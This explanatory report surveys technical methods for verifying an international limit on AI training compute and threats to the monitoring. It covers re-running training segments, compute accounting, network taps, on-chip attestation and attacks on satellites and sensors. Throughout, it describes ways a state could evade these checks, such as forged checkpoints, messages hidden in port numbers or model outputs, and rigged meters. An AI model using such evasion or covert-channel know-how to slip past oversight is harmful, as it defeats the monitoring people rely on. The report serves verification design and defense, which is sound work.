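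National intelligence agencies can recruit informants, intercept communications and break into computers without the suspected state's permission. The IAEA has often learned of violations from these agencies. Few states would want to give an international body the power to spy on them, so Baker and colleagues suggest that countries with weaker agencies could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. But an agency may be unable to publish its evidence without exposing its source. Other countries would then have to decide whether to believe an accusation they couldn't check.

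Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of all three methods unclear, because it depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. Suppose 300 people know about it and each has an independent 1% chance of revealing it. The chance that at least one does is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If each person's chance is 0.1%, the total chance falls to 26%. If the government also limits the secret to 30 people, it falls to 3%.

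Nobody knows which of these figures is closest to the truth, and past leaks can't show which one is, because the record omits the secrets that everyone kept. The people involved also wouldn't decide independently whether to leak, since a government would choose them for their loyalty and could frighten all of them by punishing one.

The number of insiders may also shrink as AI systems take over more of the engineering and research. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain, such as managers and data center maintenance staff, and say insiders could expose attempts to defeat the technical checks. One of their interviewees, who had worked in hardware manufacturing, said changing a chip's design normally takes several layers of approval, so many people in the company would know about it.

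## How the computation inside a data center can be checked

An inspector who counts the chips in a data center still doesn't know what they have been computing. To find out, the inspector needs records of the work and a way to check that they are accurate. The records could come from the developer, from instruments attached to the chips, or from the chips themselves. Researchers have designed methods for each of these sources but have tested them only on small models or in simulation, and never against a state that was trying to cheat.

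### Re-running random parts of a training run

Suppose the operator of the 10,000-chip site reports that the chips spent the last 90 days training a permitted model. Repeating the whole run would take another 10,000 chips 90 days. Shavit (2023) proposed a way to verify rules on large training runs with less computation, in which the verifier re-runs only randomly chosen pieces. He built on "proof-of-learning", a technique that Jia and colleagues published in 2021.

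The method works because training is a chain of steps. The weights before a step, the data used in it and the training code together determine the weights after it, apart from small numerical differences. A verifier can therefore test one link of the chain without repeating the rest:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the weights and anything else needed to resume training from that point. It also keeps the code and a list of the data used in each step.
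2. The developer runs every record through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same one.
3. The developer combines the hashes in pairs, hashes the pairs, and repeats this until one hash is left. It sends this hash, the Merkle root, to the verifier. The developer can no longer change any record without detection, but has revealed none of them.
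4. The verifier draws segments at random, each running from one checkpoint to the next.
5. The developer hands over the checkpoints, data and code for those segments, plus the few hashes that prove they belong under the Merkle root.
6. The verifier loads the first checkpoint of each segment, runs the training steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

The random draw has to come after the commitment. A developer who knew which segments the verifier would pick could compute those honestly and invent the rest.

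If a fraction f of the segments is false, and a re-run always exposes a false segment, the chance that k checks find at least one is:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 1% of segments are false, a verifier who checks 300 of them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false segment, the same chance as inspectors had when they sampled 300 chips at a site where 1% were missing. If only 0.1% of segments were false, the verifier would need about 3,000 checks to reach 95%.

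The computing needed for each check depends on the length of the segments. If the developer saved 10,000 checkpoints in 90 days, each segment would cover 13 minutes of the whole site's work. Re-running 300 of them would take about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, or 27 days on 1,000 similar chips. But a developer who wanted to hide a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the ban threshold in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would have to falsify about 3% of the segments. The verifier could catch that with about 90 checks, which would take eight days. More frequent checkpoints would reduce the computing needed for each check but take up more storage. Ten thousand checkpoints of a model with 500 billion weights fill at least 10,000 terabytes.

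The formula overstates the chance of detection if re-running a false segment doesn't always expose it. If re-runs exposed only half of the false segments checked, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of catching a cheater who falsified 1% of segments. The method is also poor at finding a single false segment, such as one in which someone planted a hidden behavior in the model. With 10,000 segments, 300 checks would have a 3% chance of finding it.

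### Why honest re-runs don't match exactly

Computers round numbers after each operation, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 back to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. AI chips split each sum among thousands of circuits. Different chips split it differently, and even the same chip may add in a different order from one run to the next.

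The verifier therefore has to allow some difference between the re-run and the developer's checkpoint, enough to avoid accusing honest developers but not so much that a cheater can hide false work.

Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested this on three kinds of small neural network with 100,000 to 500,000 weights. They re-ran ten segments of 50 steps from each training run. For each segment, they measured how far the re-run ended from the claimed weights, as a fraction of the distance the weights had moved. A forger who skipped the training and submitted the same checkpoint twice would score 1. They set a separate tolerance for each verifier, and on one kind of network the chip's rounding varied so much that the tolerance was as high as 0.84. One partly fabricated run passed because the segment in which training stopped scored 0.58, below that verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

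The checks caught every run in which the cheater had corrupted the training data or reversed some of the adjustments to the weights. When the cheater fabricated 10% of a run, 31% to 47% of the runs passed, depending on the network. This is close to the 35% that the formula predicts for ten checks, and Nguyen and colleagues calculate that 29 checks would catch 95% of such runs. The checks rejected no honest runs on two of the networks and 4.4% on the third.

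A shortcut that checks statistics from each training step, without re-running anything, failed against fabricated runs because a forger can copy the statistics from genuine training. Detectors using this shortcut ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The full procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as retraining the model, mainly because the verifier trained its own reference model. That would be impractical for frontier models. The ten re-runs took less than 1.5 seconds on one H100, so the compute needed at a larger scale would depend on whether a verifier could set the tolerance without a full reference run.

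Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, found a way to set the threshold for cheating with less work. They compared gradients, the adjustments that a training step calculates for each weight. They ran the same honest training on ten types of Nvidia and AMD chips, recorded the largest differences between the gradients, tripled them and treated anything beyond that as cheating. The tests covered language, vision and image-generation models, the largest of which was Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion weights.

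The method caught every instance of four kinds of cheating, including skipping a tenth of the data and using less precise arithmetic. Su and colleagues also tested an attack in which a cheater who knew the rule tried to push the model toward chosen wrong answers while keeping every change within the tolerance. On Qwen3-4B, this attack worked 86% of the time without the check and never with it. An older method, which compared weights instead of gradients, let every such attack through when the checkpoints were 2,000 steps apart.

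With checkpoints that far apart, and five verifiers each re-running 5% of the segments, the system added 14.3% to the computation needed for training. It needed 46.5 gigabytes of storage, whereas saving every step would have taken 90.6 terabytes. These figures are for a modeled run of a million steps, based on measurements from one consumer graphics card. The run trained only 25 million of the model's weights.

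At most 1.1% of honest segments failed the check. This was the worst case, in which Su and colleagues set the tolerance on one dataset and used it on another. Most other combinations gave 0.1% or less. But false alarms add up over many checks:

| Honest segments that fail | Chance of at least one false alarm in 300 checks |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% |
| 1.1% | 96% |

A treaty verifier therefore couldn't treat one mismatch as proof of a violation. It would have to rerun the segment, preferably on several kinds of chip, and give the developer a chance to explain.

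Both studies are encouraging about accidental differences and ordinary fraud, but neither tested a state adversary. Su and colleagues considered a cloud company that cheats to save money. In their example, a million-step run has 500 segments, and the verifiers check 25. If five segments were false, the verifiers would have only a 23% chance of catching at least one, so the system relies on the threat of losing a deposit, about $500 in this example, to make cheating unprofitable. That threat would hardly deter a state that wanted a prohibited model. Nguyen and colleagues didn't test an attacker who adapted to their checks or build the ledger meant to hold the commitments.

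### Records that reproduce but are still false

A successful re-run shows that the code, applied to the data, gives the claimed result, but not that the code actually trains a model. Baker and colleagues describe a developer who hides finished weights in the "training data" and submits code that copies them into place. The verifier's re-run would match, even though the model had learned nothing from the declared data.

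A developer could also join pieces of different training runs. Each piece would pass, and random checks would probably miss the few places where they join. The verifier can catch this with little computation by requiring that each segment's ending checkpoint have the same hash as the next segment's starting checkpoint, and that the final checkpoint match the finished model. Su and colleagues built this rule into their system, whereas Nguyen and colleagues left it for later.

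Other defenses restrict what a forger can choose. The developer could be required to start from verifiably random weights and feed in the data in a verifiably random order, which would defeat tricks that depend on carefully arranged data. The verifier could also test whether each checkpoint shows memorization of the most recent training data, as genuine checkpoints do. And it could supply the part of the program that updates the weights, so that the developer's code can't overwrite them directly.

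Random ordering can't be used in some kinds of reinforcement learning, because the model produces its own training data as it goes and the data can't be shuffled beforehand. Baker and colleagues suggest checking how the model generated the data instead. They acknowledge that all these defenses are heuristics with little experimental testing, and that a new attack may get around them.

If the site had been running a chatbot instead of training a model, the verifier could re-run a random sample of prompts and compare the answers. The same approach works for some scientific computing, such as physics simulations, whose intermediate states serve as checkpoints. Cryptocurrency mining is easier to check, because anyone can confirm the output quickly without repeating the work.

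### Comparing declared work with capacity

Re-execution can confirm that the declared work took place, but the chips may have done other work. Compute accounting checks for this by comparing the compute that the declared work needed with the compute the chips could have supplied. If the two are nearly equal, the chips could not also have run a large secret job.

The verifier would estimate the chips' activity with analog sensors, which measure physical quantities such as electric power, temperature or electromagnetic emissions. Suppose meters on the site's 1,250 servers show that all 10,000 chips were busy for the full 90 days, or 21.6 million chip-hours. The operator declares jobs that add up to 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and re-execution confirms them. The time those jobs needed is:

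Chip-hours = declared FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per chip-hour × utilization)

An H100's peak is about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour. The operator says that the jobs ran at 30% utilization, which would account for every chip-hour. But if its engineers achieved more than 30%, the jobs finished sooner and the chips had time for other work.

| True utilization | Chip-hours the declared jobs needed | Unreported work the chips could do in the remaining time |
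|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6 million | None |
| 35% | 18.5 million | 3.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 40% | 16.2 million | 7.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 50% | 13.0 million | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

Over 90 days, each percentage point of utilization at this site equals about 8 × 10²³ FLOP. An error of 1.3 points in the utilization estimate would be enough to hide a training run at the draft treaty's ban threshold. Baker and colleagues report that real utilization ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the job, the hardware and the quality of the code, so the verifier can't assume a typical value.

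The verifier could protect itself by assuming that every operator is highly efficient. Training runs commonly reach about 50% efficiency, according to Baker and colleagues. But an honest operator that ran at 30% could not then account for 8.6 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest basing the assumption on what similar clusters have achieved, and helping less efficient operators to reach it.

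A second approach uses the energy reading to estimate the number of operations directly:

Operations = energy used × operations per unit of energy

The second factor is hard to determine precisely. It depends on the number format, the clock speed, the temperature and how much data the chip moves to and from memory. When Meta trained Llama 3, the training speed varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day, which is a large part of the roughly 3% error allowed at the example site. Chips also repeat some calculations during training because that can be faster than storing the results. The repeats use energy but don't count toward the size of the training run, so the verifier would have to limit how many it accepts.

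In the third approach, the verifier compares the pattern of a job's power use or data traffic over time with the pattern the declared job should produce. The verifier could learn the expected pattern by running the declared job on similar hardware. Baker and colleagues list as an open question whether a cheater could complete a job in fewer chip-hours while keeping its pattern the same.

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, using measurements such as power, network traffic and memory use. But these tests took place in cooperative environments, and nobody has systematically tested the software on jobs disguised to look like something else. No published study has measured how often power readings alone would cause a false alarm. Distinguishing a permitted training run from a banned one is also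 much harder than distinguishing training from other work.

Measuring a data center's power use more precisely takes more equipment. A few ordinary meters can cover a whole building, but their readings include the power used by the cooling system and everything else inside. Measuring each chip separately could require redesigning the servers and making thousands of sensors for a single site. Inspectors would also have to look for hidden cables and unmetered generators.

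An operator can also distort the comparison by exaggerating its declared work. It could report the same job twice, which a verifier can detect by looking for duplicates, or submit code padded with useless calculations that the chips never performed. Baker and colleagues consider the padded code harder to catch.

### Recording what enters and leaves the site

A secret training run is much less useful if the finished model can't leave the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a network tap designed for this purpose, called a Secure Gateway Device. It would sit on every data cable between the cluster and the outside world, usually just inside the point where the site decrypts incoming traffic.

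The device would hash the contents of all traffic in both directions and send only the hashes to the verifier. The operator would store the original data. Later the verifier could pick some hashes and ask the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers would re-run the work and check that it produces the same traffic. An operator that had sent out a secret model would have to explain a large amount of data that no declared job could have produced.

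Even if the contents are hashed, a sender can hide a message elsewhere in the network traffic. For example, each connection uses a numbered port, and the sender can often choose the number. Choosing between ports 5000 and 5001 conveys one bit. At 1,000 connections per second, this adds up to about 10 megabytes a day. The device would therefore replace such numbers with random ones, set unused fields to zero and release the data on a fixed schedule, so that the timing couldn't carry a message either.

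This creates a problem of trust. Whoever supplied the random numbers could use them to send messages, and a processor made by one side might leak the other side's secrets. Cankaya and colleagues avoid the need for a processor that both sides trust in two ways:

- **Coin flips.** Each side's machine picks a number and commits to it before seeing the other's. Both then reveal their numbers, and the device combines them. The result is unpredictable as long as one side chose at random.
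- **Optical splitters.** These are simple glass components that divide the light in a fiber, giving each side a copy of what the other side's equipment sends. The operator can confirm that the verifier receives only correct hashes, and the verifier can confirm that the device used the agreed random numbers. Neither can alter the signal the other sees.

Hashes can also reveal the data behind them if those data are easy to guess. A chatbot often sends its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. There are only about 200,000 possible tokens, so the verifier could calculate the hash of each one in advance and use the list to look up every token in the answer. Cankaya and colleagues recommend putting at least ten tokens into each message, or hashing many messages together.

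They have simulated the device in software but haven't built it. The simulation ran at about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data center carries 100 gigabits per second, about 2,500 times as much. They point out that other engineers have built equipment that cleans up traffic at 100 gigabits per second and that stock exchanges already use fast network taps, so the speed looks achievable.

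The costs are also estimates. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the operator of a 100,000-chip cluster would need about €22.5 million worth of hard drives to store a year of outgoing traffic, which is less than 1% of the cost of the data center. They assume very wasteful storage and think better data management could cut the cost by a factor of 100 or more.

The largest remaining gap is in the chatbot's answers. Because re-runs don't match exactly, the verifier has to accept small deviations, and an operator could encode a message in them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate the leak at 0.1 bits per token. For a cluster of 200,000 chips at full speed, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. At the same rate per chip, the 10,000-chip site would take about 46 days.

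This worst case assumes that the operator controls every answer. Progress on exact re-runs could close most of the gap. Many systems for running models already give identical results each time if the hardware, software and grouping of prompts stay the same. In April 2026 DeepSeek published software that does this for a large model in commercial use, reportedly with little loss of speed.

Even a perfect gateway wouldn't show what the chips were computing or stop someone from carrying a model out on a drive. Taps on the cables between chips would reveal more about the computation, because chips constantly exchange intermediate results during training. But the hardware for the fastest of these connections is proprietary or packaged with the chips, so Baker and colleagues expect manufacturers would have to redesign it. A tap on slower cables, such as those between servers, would be easier to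 install but would miss some of the traffic. In either case, the verifier could analyze the data only if they were unencrypted or the operator shared the key. Researchers also haven't yet shown that records of this traffic can rule out a second, hidden job.

### Chips that keep their own records

The most direct evidence would come from the AI chip itself. Many chips already have secure boot, which makes them start only with software that carries an approved signature. Under an agreement, the approved software could include a program that logs what the chip does. At the end of a job, the chip would attest to its work, rather than its location, by signing a certificate that, for example, the model with a certain hash came from certain code and data.

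A developer could withhold the certificates of forbidden jobs. To prevent this, Baker and colleagues propose making secure boot permanent, so that the chip can never run without the logging program and the certificates cover all of its work. A limited version of the certificates exists as open-source software, but recognizing a model whose weights someone has deliberately scrambled in memory remains an unsolved problem.

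The main difficulty is trusting the chip. As with location data, neither China nor the United States would readily believe logs from chips that the other's companies had designed. Ordinary flaws are also common. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of these security features. Baker and colleagues warn that trustworthy attestation may require replacing millions of chips, because engineers can't fix a flaw in the circuits after manufacture.

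Counting operations is a more modest goal than recording whole jobs. The H100 already has counters for operations, data traffic and power use, but its designers meant them for finding software problems, and an operator can access them through the chip's built-in software. One proposal would add 10,000 tiny security circuits to each chip, using less than 1% of an H100's transistors. Each circuit would hold an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip would need a new license when the allowance ran out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes on-chip metering as needing research and cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years before enough chips had it.

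### A separate processor beside the chip

Petrie and colleagues proposed Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (FlexHEG), a design in which a separate chip, called a guarantee processor, does the checking. It sits with the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure and monitors all the instructions and data that go in and out, so it could count operations, log jobs or, in some versions, block forbidden ones.

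Keeping the guarantee processor separate from the AI chip could make it easier to secure. Makers of AI chips often accept weaker security in return for speed. A guarantee processor could be simple, with a published design that experts from both sides have examined. Some versions could also be added to servers with existing AI chips, so states wouldn't have to replace the chips.

However, the whole scheme would depend on one processor and its enclosure. All the AI chip's traffic would also pass through the guarantee processor, and according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down. Even a short delay might matter in a cluster where thousands of chips wait for each other's results at every step.

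### Analyzing the records without revealing the model

Most of these methods produce records that a developer would never hand to a rival government. For instance, the verifier needs a checkpoint to re-run a training segment, and a late checkpoint is nearly the finished model. Shavit and others have therefore suggested a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that both sides have secured.

The verifier would supply and operate the computers, so the developer couldn't make them report a false match. The developer would control the building around them to keep information from leaking out. It could block radio signals with a metal enclosure, supervise the operators, search them for storage devices when they leave, and limit what the cluster sends outside.

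To check a segment, the developer would bring the checkpoints, data and code to the cluster. The cluster would confirm that their hashes match the earlier commitment, run the training steps and report whether the result was within the tolerance. Three hundred answers of "match" or "no match" take up 300 bits, while a one-terabyte model takes up eight trillion. The developer could therefore release the answers and be confident that the model had not leaked. How much more detail a state should have to disclose after a mismatch is a political question.

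The verifier could use the same cluster to run safety tests on the declared model, after checking the model's hash to confirm it was the right one. The verifier would control how much of the tests the developer saw, which would make it harder to train a model just to pass them.

Choosing the chips for the cluster is harder. Re-runs match best on the same type of chip that the developer used, but the verifier may suspect that this type contains a hidden flaw. Baker and colleagues suggest having the developer convert its code to run on chips the verifier trusts and comparing the results. Simulating the suspect chip in software would avoid the problem, but one of the experts they interviewed estimated that it would take about 10,000 times as much computation as using the real chip, so it would work only for very small samples.

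The cluster would also need to be larger than the word "small" suggests. The 1,000 chips in the earlier example cost about $30 million at 2025 prices and would need over a week to complete 90 checks at one site. A regime covering dozens of sites would need several such clusters, shorter segments or fewer checks.

### How ready the methods are

| Method | Readiness | Access required | Main remaining gap |
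|---|---|---|---|
| Re-execution of training | Laboratory tests on models of up to about 4 billion weights | Checkpoints, data and code | Forged records that still reproduce |
| Compute accounting | Rough power metering possible now; precise accounting needs research | Meters on servers or chips, and confirmed declarations | An error of 1.3 points in utilization could hide a banned run at the example site |
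| Network tap at the site boundary | Design and software simulation | Every cable in and out, and stored traffic | Messages hidden in a model's answers |
| Network taps between chips | Early design; the strongest version needs new hardware | The cluster's internal network, unencrypted or with shared keys | No proven way to rule out a hidden job |
| On-chip attestation | Limited versions exist; secure ones need research | Chips with trusted security features, and their makers' cooperation | Trust in the manufacturer |
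| Guarantee processor (FlexHEG) | Design | A sealed enclosure around each chip or server | Unknown effect on speed |
| Trusted cluster | Proposed, but needs a jointly secured site | The developer's most sensitive records, under its supervision | Chips that both sides trust |

Re-execution and compute accounting are the most developed methods, and they complement each other. Re-execution confirms the declared work that accounting relies on, and accounting limits the spare compute a cheater could use to forge records. But accounting is still much too imprecise for a threshold as low as the draft treaty's.

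A first realistic trial need not be expensive. Cankaya and colleagues think one AI server, a gateway device made from reprogrammable chips, and a second server for checking would be enough to represent a much larger site. They expect the work to take a small team of engineers a few months, and they want specialists in computer and physical security to try to break the resulting system.

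## Threats to satellites, sensors and inspectors, and technical defenses

A state could interfere with the monitoring instead of finding a better place to hide a prohibited training run. It has five basic ways to do so.

| What the state does | Example at a data center | Main technical defense |
|---|---|---|
| Destroys the instrument | A fire ruins the power meters | Spare instruments, and copies of the records elsewhere |
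| Disrupts it temporarily | Someone jams the link that carries the readings | An alarm when data stop, and a second channel |
| Feeds it false data | A rigged meter reports half the true power | Signed readings, seals, and devices that both sides have vetted |
| Conceals the activity | A hidden cable bypasses the meter | A different kind of instrument |
| Denies access | The host unplugs a camera or turns inspectors away | Remote readings, and sources the host doesn't control |

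How much this would help depends on how long the verifier can go without observations. A large data center takes months to build, so a satellite that misses one week of construction can photograph the site the next week. The verifier has much less time inside a declared data center. The 10,000-chip site from the earlier examples passes the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in three days, so the whole violation could take place during a week without readings.

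No AI verification system operates yet, so nobody has attacked one. The evidence about possible attacks comes from wars, nuclear and chemical inspections, and computer simulations. It is good evidence of what states can do to similar equipment, but it can't show how often they would do it under an AI agreement.

### Satellites and ground stations

Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries that are developing counterspace capabilities, or means of attacking satellites. Germany was added this year. The United States, Russia and China have the largest arsenals, according to Breaking Defense's *As more nations seek counterspace chops, GPS jamming also rises* (2026). Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation said in CSIS's panel discussion *What Are the Biggest Space Threats in 2026?* (2026) that only those three countries and India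 have carried out destructive tests. The tests left 6,904 cataloged pieces of debris, of which 2,773 are still in orbit.

In active conflicts, however, states have used only non-destructive methods against satellites. These methods also suit a state cheating on an AI agreement better than destructive ones do. *Counterspace Capabilities* (Azcárate Ortega and Samson, 2025) compares the main methods by whether the damage lasts and how easily the victim can identify the attacker.

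| Method | Damage | Identifying the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Missiles, collisions in orbit, strikes on ground stations | Likely permanent | Relatively easy |
| Lasers and high-powered microwaves | Temporary or permanent | Can be hard |
| Jamming (drowning out a signal) and spoofing (imitating one) | Generally temporary | Difficult |
| Cyberattacks | Generally temporary | Difficult |

American officials say their military space systems face temporary interference daily or almost daily, according to Military Times' *Space warfare in 2026* (2026). That frequency covers jamming, lasers and cyberattacks together, so it doesn't show how often imaging satellites face interference.

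Lasers are the most direct threat to imaging satellites. They can blind a satellite temporarily or permanently, according to *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds* (2026), an article about a 2026 report from the US Defense Intelligence Agency. U.S. Space Force's *Space Threat Fact Sheet* says China has several ground-based lasers that can disrupt or damage satellite sensors. Both assessments come from the American military, which has an interest in presenting the threat as serious. A laser would be an awkward way to hide a data center, because a camera that failed only over one area would show analysts where to look.

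An attacker can disrupt a satellite's service by attacking the ground stations it depends on or its links to them. On February 24, 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, a cyberattack disabled much of a satellite internet network run by the American company Viasat. The attack targeted the network's military users, but tens of thousands of civilians also lost their connections, according to Azcárate Ortega and Samson. *The Counterspace Surge* (Samson and Brett, 2026) reports that by March 2025 the Russian and Ukrainian sides had carried out 161 cyber operations against the space sector during the war, or about four a month.

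The main defense is to have more satellites and ground stations than an attacker can disable. Suppose ten satellites each photograph a site once a day at evenly spaced times. Losing one would lengthen the average gap between pictures from 2.4 hours to 2.7. *Countering Russian escalation in space* (Klein and Starling-Daniels, 2026) argues that making an attack useless in this way will do more to deter Russia than threatening to retaliate. Replacing lost satellites quickly also helps. In a 2023 exercise, the US Space Force moved a satellite from the warehouse to orbit and had it working within a week. DeAnna Burt, the service's former chief operations officer, told RFE/RL's *Matryoshka Satellites, Robotic Arms* (2026) that the Space Force had yet to do this on a large scale.

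Having many satellites offers less protection against a weapon that damages a whole region of space. PBS's *Intelligence agencies suspect Russia is developing anti-satellite weapon to target Starlink service* describes a suspected Russian weapon that would release pellets into the path of Starlink satellites. Russia also appears to be developing a nuclear device for use in orbit, which the Defense Intelligence Agency believes could disable thousands of satellites. As of September 2025, Russia had neither deployed nor tested the device, according to the Secure World Foundation. Placing some satellites in much higher orbits would reduce the risk of losing all of them at once. But either weapon would endanger the satellites of many countries, including Russia and its partners, so a state is unlikely to use one to hide a training run. The weapons are more of a threat to monitoring during a war.

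### False readings from orbit

A verifier would eventually notice that a satellite had gone blind, but might never notice one that sent plausible false data. In *Silent Subversion*, Vanlyssel, Roman and Anwar (2026) tested this in NASA's simulator for small satellites, assuming that someone had tampered with a part from an outside supplier before launch. In the simulation, the part imitated the satellite's star tracker, which works out which way the satellite is pointing, and the ground station accepted the false readings as genuine.

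A false direction could give a verifier a sharp, authentic photograph of the wrong place. Analysts could catch the error by comparing the roads and buildings in the photograph with older images, which would be easy near a city and harder in a desert.

The experiment shows that standard ground software can fail to notice such a deception. The attack isn't necessarily easy to carry out, since it requires access to the supply chain and detailed knowledge of the satellite. Vanlyssel and colleagues know of no publicly confirmed case in orbit. They recommend cryptographic authentication of each component's messages, checks on where parts came from, and software that detects odd behavior in flight. Small satellites have little power and computing capacity to spare for these defenses.

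An attacker can also alter satellite data as it is sent to the ground. Vanlyssel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers used a ground transmitter to insert false wildfires into satellite imagery. If the satellite signed each image before sending it, the receiving station could reject any image without a valid signature. Signing would not help against a tampered camera, because the satellite would sign the false images too. Comparing the images with those from a satellite built by another company would be a better check.

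A state can hide equipment from satellites without tampering with them. Satellites follow predictable orbits, so the state can move equipment between passes, and it can cover cooling units or build them into the walls. More satellites shorten the gaps between passes, and radar works through clouds and in darkness. FPRI (2026), an American think tank, finds that commercial radar satellites alarm Russian military analysts because they undermine Russia's traditional reliance on camouflage. Radar is less useful for monitoring data centers because the chips are under a roof.

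### Commercial imagery providers

Many governments have no spy satellites and, like most independent researchers, would have to buy images. In 2026 one possible supplier, the Finnish radar imaging firm ICEYE, found Russian military satellites following one of its own.

Four satellites that Russia launched in April moved in late May into the orbital plane of ICEYE-X36, a satellite whose data help the Ukrainian armed forces, according to RUSI's *Checkmate?* (2026). Two satellites in the same plane circle the Earth along the same tilted ring, so one can approach the other without using much fuel. Clayton Swope of CSIS told the May panel that most satellites in low orbit have no reason to match another's plane, and that he finds such a match more worrying than closeness alone.

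By October, one of the four satellites had come within a kilometer of ICEYE-X36 without the owner's consent, according to Aviation Week's *Russian Satellite Maneuvers In Close Proximity of Iceye Satellite* (2026). The Insider's *Russian military satellite comes within 26 meters of U.S.-Finnish spacecraft* (2026) gives a distance of 26 meters, citing an orbit-tracking service. That figure is doubtful, because UNN's *How did it happen that a Russian satellite nearly collided with ICEYE* (2026) reports estimates from 26 meters to several kilometers. It also reports no evidence that Russia tried to destroy ICEYE-X36.

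Nobody outside Russia knows the purpose. In a June analysis, RUSI judged that the most likely aim was to intercept or jam the satellite's signals. Intimidation would take Russia less effort if it worked, because moving ICEYE-X36 out of the way would use up its fuel and change the area it covers. The satellite weighs less than 100 kilograms and probably carries little fuel for escape and no defenses. ICEYE's customers are protected mainly by the company's other satellites.

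According to FPRI, in Russian military thinking the satellites of Maxar and Planet, two American companies, are now legitimate targets because their pictures help Ukraine. Supplying evidence against a state in an AI dispute might put a company in less danger, since those pictures wouldn't be guiding missiles, but the same satellites would also take pictures for military use.

After ICEYE agreed in 2022 to supply Ukraine, a pro-Russian hacker group called on its followers to flood the company's website with traffic, but gave them an address belonging to the European Space Agency. Samson and Brett can't say whether the group gave the wrong address by mistake.

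A government can also cut off access to images from its own country's satellite companies without attacking any satellites. In March 2025 the United States temporarily suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images it had been supplying through a government program. An international inspectorate that relied on American companies would face the same risk whenever it investigated something the US government did not want investigated. It could reduce the risk by buying from companies in several countries and by keeping its own archive of past images, which it could still use during a suspension.

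### Meters, taps and chips inside data centers

An attack on a data center can also destroy the monitoring equipment inside it. On March 1, 2026, during the war with Iran, drones hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, power loss, and water damage from firefighting (The Indian Express, *Iran strikes AWS infra*). In September, Amazon said it could not restart several of the sites (Geo News, *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres*, 2026). *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that some customers' data were permanently lost.

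These were ordinary cloud data centers in a war zone, and nobody was using them to verify an agreement. Still, they show how one event can disable everything in a building at once. A power meter, a camera and a network tap are not independent checks if they share an electricity supply.

A fire could also destroy data that the verifier needs. In the network tap that Cankaya and colleagues designed, the operator stores the site's outgoing traffic and the verifier holds only hashes of it. If the drives burned, the verifier could use the hashes to check whether a surviving copy was genuine, but not to restore the lost data. The operator could keep a second, encrypted copy in another city, which would roughly double the cost of storage.

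In peacetime, the greater danger is a working sensor that reports false data. In the best-known case, the Stuxnet malware damaged hundreds of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. Vanlyssel and colleagues cite this case to explain why they took false data from trusted components seriously. The makers of Stuxnet were outsiders who never had physical control of the plant's sensors, whereas a data center's operator, who would be the suspect, would have that control.

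A verifier can make such deception harder by having each sensor sign its readings with a private key and include a time and serial number in each message. The host could then not alter a reading or replay one from a quieter day, and a gap in the serial numbers would show that a message was missing. But the signature shows only which device sent the reading. If the host ran an unmetered cable to a rack, the meter would work correctly and still report too little power. The verifier therefore also needs to measure something that is hard to fake at the same time, such as the heat that the cooling system removes, although comparing the two would reveal only a large diversion of power.

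The verifier also has to know whether anyone has opened the device. People can break a seal, such as a loop of optical fiber threaded through the lid, but they can't remove and replace it without leaving a trace. A simple seal shows tampering only when an inspector next looks at it, which could be months too late for a training run. A better enclosure would detect when it was opened and erase the signing key, so that the readings stopped at once. Baker and colleagues list tamper-proof enclosures for servers among the equipment that engineers still have to develop or identify, and they want outside teams to try to break them.

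### Devices that both sides can trust

Seals protect a meter after installation, but someone could have rigged it at the factory. The host will suspect hidden microphones or transmitters if the verifier supplies the meters, and the verifier will suspect false readings if the host does. The two sides could agree on a published design and each inspect the meters, but a thorough inspection may destroy a meter, in which case the inspected meter can't be the one installed.

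Random selection offers a way out. Suppose the example site needs 1,250 meters, one for each eight-chip server. The host delivers 1,400, and the verifier picks 150 at random to take apart. How many rigged meters would a cheater need? At 40% utilization, about 41 servers could complete a training run at the draft treaty's limit in 90 days. If 41 of the delivered meters were rigged, the chance that none of them would be among the 150 is:

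(1,250 ÷ 1,400) × (1,249 ÷ 1,399) × … × (1,210 ÷ 1,360) ≈ 0.9%

The verifier would have a better than 99% chance of finding at least one rigged meter. If only one meter were rigged, it would escape detection 89% of the time, but it could hide only eight chips. The host could use the same procedure to look for hidden transmitters in devices the verifier supplied. However, a single transmitter might be enough to steal a secret, and random selection is unlikely to find just one.

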